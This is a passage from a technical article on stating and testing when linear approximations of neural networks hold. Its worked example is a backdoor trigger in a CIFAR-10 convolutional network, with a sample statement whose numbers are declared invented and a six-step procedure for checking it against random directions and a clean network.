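| Earlier evidence | Sign of the classifier's score | Every direction | Length 2ε | None given | Accuracy of the real and linear models |
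| Lipschitz and Taylor | Hidden state | Gaussian noise | None given | None given | Detection performance |
| Explicit remainder | One output score | One replaced activation | The replacement itself | Calculated bound | Bound held in 82% and 95% of cases |
| Measured tolerance | Embedding | Random and chosen directions | Measured for each image | 10% or 50% | Distribution over 1,000 images |

### A complete statement for a backdoor

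Research on attribution offers a precedent for fuller statements. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attribution results are meaningful only relative to a method's assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They want researchers to report, among other choices, the distribution of shifts, which determines what neighbourhood counts as local.

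For a backdoor, a complete statement might read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

The claim covers one trained convolutional network with tanh units and all clean CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class. The shift is sv, where v is the unit vector in the trigger's direction and s is any number from −0.4 to 0.4. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and shifted values are not clipped. The output is the ten logits, each minus their average. For at least 95% of the images, at every s in this range, the length of the remainder is at most 10% of the length of the linear prediction, or at most 0.005 where the prediction is shorter than 0.05. On the same images, in every hidden layer, at most 2% of units have a slope that falls below 70% of its starting value anywhere along the shift, and at most 2% have one that rises by more than 0.3.

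Subtracting the average removes any change common to all ten logits, since such a change has no effect on the softmax. Limiting the remaining difference between response and prediction to 10% of the prediction's length controls both length and direction, since it keeps the angle between the two below 6 degrees. The absolute limit of 0.005 covers images where the linear prediction is close to zero and a relative error means little.

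The white 3 by 3 backdoor patch described earlier has a length of about 5.2, so the stated range of s would cover less than 8% of its full strength. An argument about the complete trigger would need the range to reach 5.2.

Inside a transformer, a statement of the range of validity must also name the variable that shifts. Edin and colleagues prove that the output can be very sensitive to an attention weight and almost insensitive to the score that determines it.

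### Limiting saturation along the shift

The limits on slopes guard against errors in individual units that cancel in the total response. In the partly saturated layer described earlier, the total was close to its linear prediction even though no single unit's response was. A test of the total alone could pass on one image and fail on another where the errors cancel less well.

If a unit's pre-activation moves steadily, its response is the shift in the pre-activation times the average slope along the way. If the slope never falls below 70% of its starting value, the response is therefore at least 70% of the prediction. It is usually higher. For a tanh unit that starts at 0, the slope falls to 70% of its starting value after a shift of 0.62, where the response is 89% of the prediction.

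Checking only the end of the shift could miss saturation in deeper layers, where pre-activations may not move in one direction. A tanh unit's pre-activation could go from 0 to 2 and back to 0, so that its slope is the same at both ends but nearly flat in between. The limit on rising slopes covers units that start out saturated and that the trigger moves out of saturation.

Counting the flat units can distinguish layers that have the same average saturation. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Chiefa and colleagues use, an average of 0.02 could mean that every unit is slightly flat or that 2% of the units are completely flat. But the count treats all units alike, and 2% of a layer with 512 units is about ten units, which might be enough to carry a backdoor, so the limit on the remainder is still necessary.

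Several recent papers name saturation as a limit on linear approximations. Chiefa and colleagues write that the linear approximation of their proton network holds only while its tanh units stay in their linear range. They also suggest that slightly saturated networks might follow a Taylor series with a fixed number of higher terms. "From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations" attributes poor results from output-layer gradients to saturated probabilities. For Llama-2 on TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.58 with output-layer gradients and 0.76 with gradients from the last transformer block. "Whose Effect Is It?" also discusses saturated attention, and it cites a 2025 list of open problems that includes whether the first-order approximation is adequate.

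### Running the test

The following procedure would test the invented statement.

1. Compute the linear prediction J(x)v for each image. Automatic differentiation can do this without building the full Jacobian.
2. Apply the shift sv at several sizes, with both signs. Szymkowiak and colleagues used 17 sizes, each about 1.78 times the one before.
3. Compare the response with the linear prediction in length and direction, and calculate the length of the remainder.
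4. Record the slope of every hidden unit at x and at each shifted input.
5. Repeat the measurements along random directions, and on a clean network with the same architecture and training data.
6. Report the distribution over images, including the share that fails at each size.

Testing shifts of several sizes prevents a chance match with the linear prediction from hiding an error. As a shift along a random direction grows, an image encoder's response first exceeds the linear prediction and later falls below it, so at some size in between it has exactly the predicted length. A test at that size alone would miss the error unless it also compared the response's direction with the predicted one.

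Positive and negative shifts need separate results, because averaging over the two signs cancels much of the error from curvature. An attacker adds the trigger with only one sign, so the test has to pass for that sign alone.

Measurements along random directions and in a clean network serve as the comparison. If the response departs from the linear prediction at about the same shift size in every case, the departure is not evidence of a backdoor.

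The report should keep images that fail at the smallest size and images that never fail, since dropping either group would bias the median. Using more images also makes the pass rate more precise. If 95% pass, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 images and 3 points with 50.

Rounding limits the smallest useful shift. In single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, a computer stores a logit near 10 in steps of about 0.000001, so a response of 0.00001 may be off by around 10%. The rounding error does not shrink with the shift. Szymkowiak and colleagues divide the squared response by the squared size η² and fit the values at the three smallest sizes to

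a + b/η²,

where the second term represents rounding. They exclude any size at which that term makes up at least 5% of the measured value. For random directions, this removed only 0.056% of the measurements. Repeating the smallest shifts in double precision is another way to check them.

Clipping is a problem mainly for large shifts. Szymkowiak and colleagues expect shifts below about 0.2 gray levels to cause clipping only in pixel values already at 0 or 1, which make up 0.03% of the values in their median image. A trigger at full strength can push many more values past the limits. The invented statement leaves out clipping, so a second run with clipping would show how the network responds to the images an attacker could submit.

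### Methods that work outside the linear regime

A method can work even when its shifts are too large for the linear prediction to hold. Good results show that the method is useful, but the linear prediction's "validity cannot be inferred from that success", as Szymkowiak and colleagues write.

In Pal and Vidal's experiments, the smoothing defence raised the real classifier's accuracy under the repeated attack from 47.7% to 75.1%, so it helps in practice. But their proof that smoothing is the best response to the one-step attack depends on the linear model, and the higher accuracy does not rule out a better defence.

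Often a method needs less than a proportional response. ODIN may need only the correct sign of the change in its score. *Quantum Tunneling-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) uses a linear approximation to predict how noise in a network's weights affects the variance of the output. It needs only a correct ranking, because it uses the predictions to choose among possible allocations. In a small digit classifier, the measured sensitivity stayed constant to within 2% for noise up to 0.01. At the noise levels of interest, around 0.15 and above, the variance was 1.7 to 2.9 times the prediction. The order of the allocations still stayed the same across the noise range, which is evidence that the method can rank them correctly even when the predicted variances are too low.

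Researchers can also test the conclusion of a derivation directly. "From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations" reports a correlation of 0.855 between its detection score and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. This supports using the score as a measure of sharpness, whether or not the hidden state responds in proportion to the noise.
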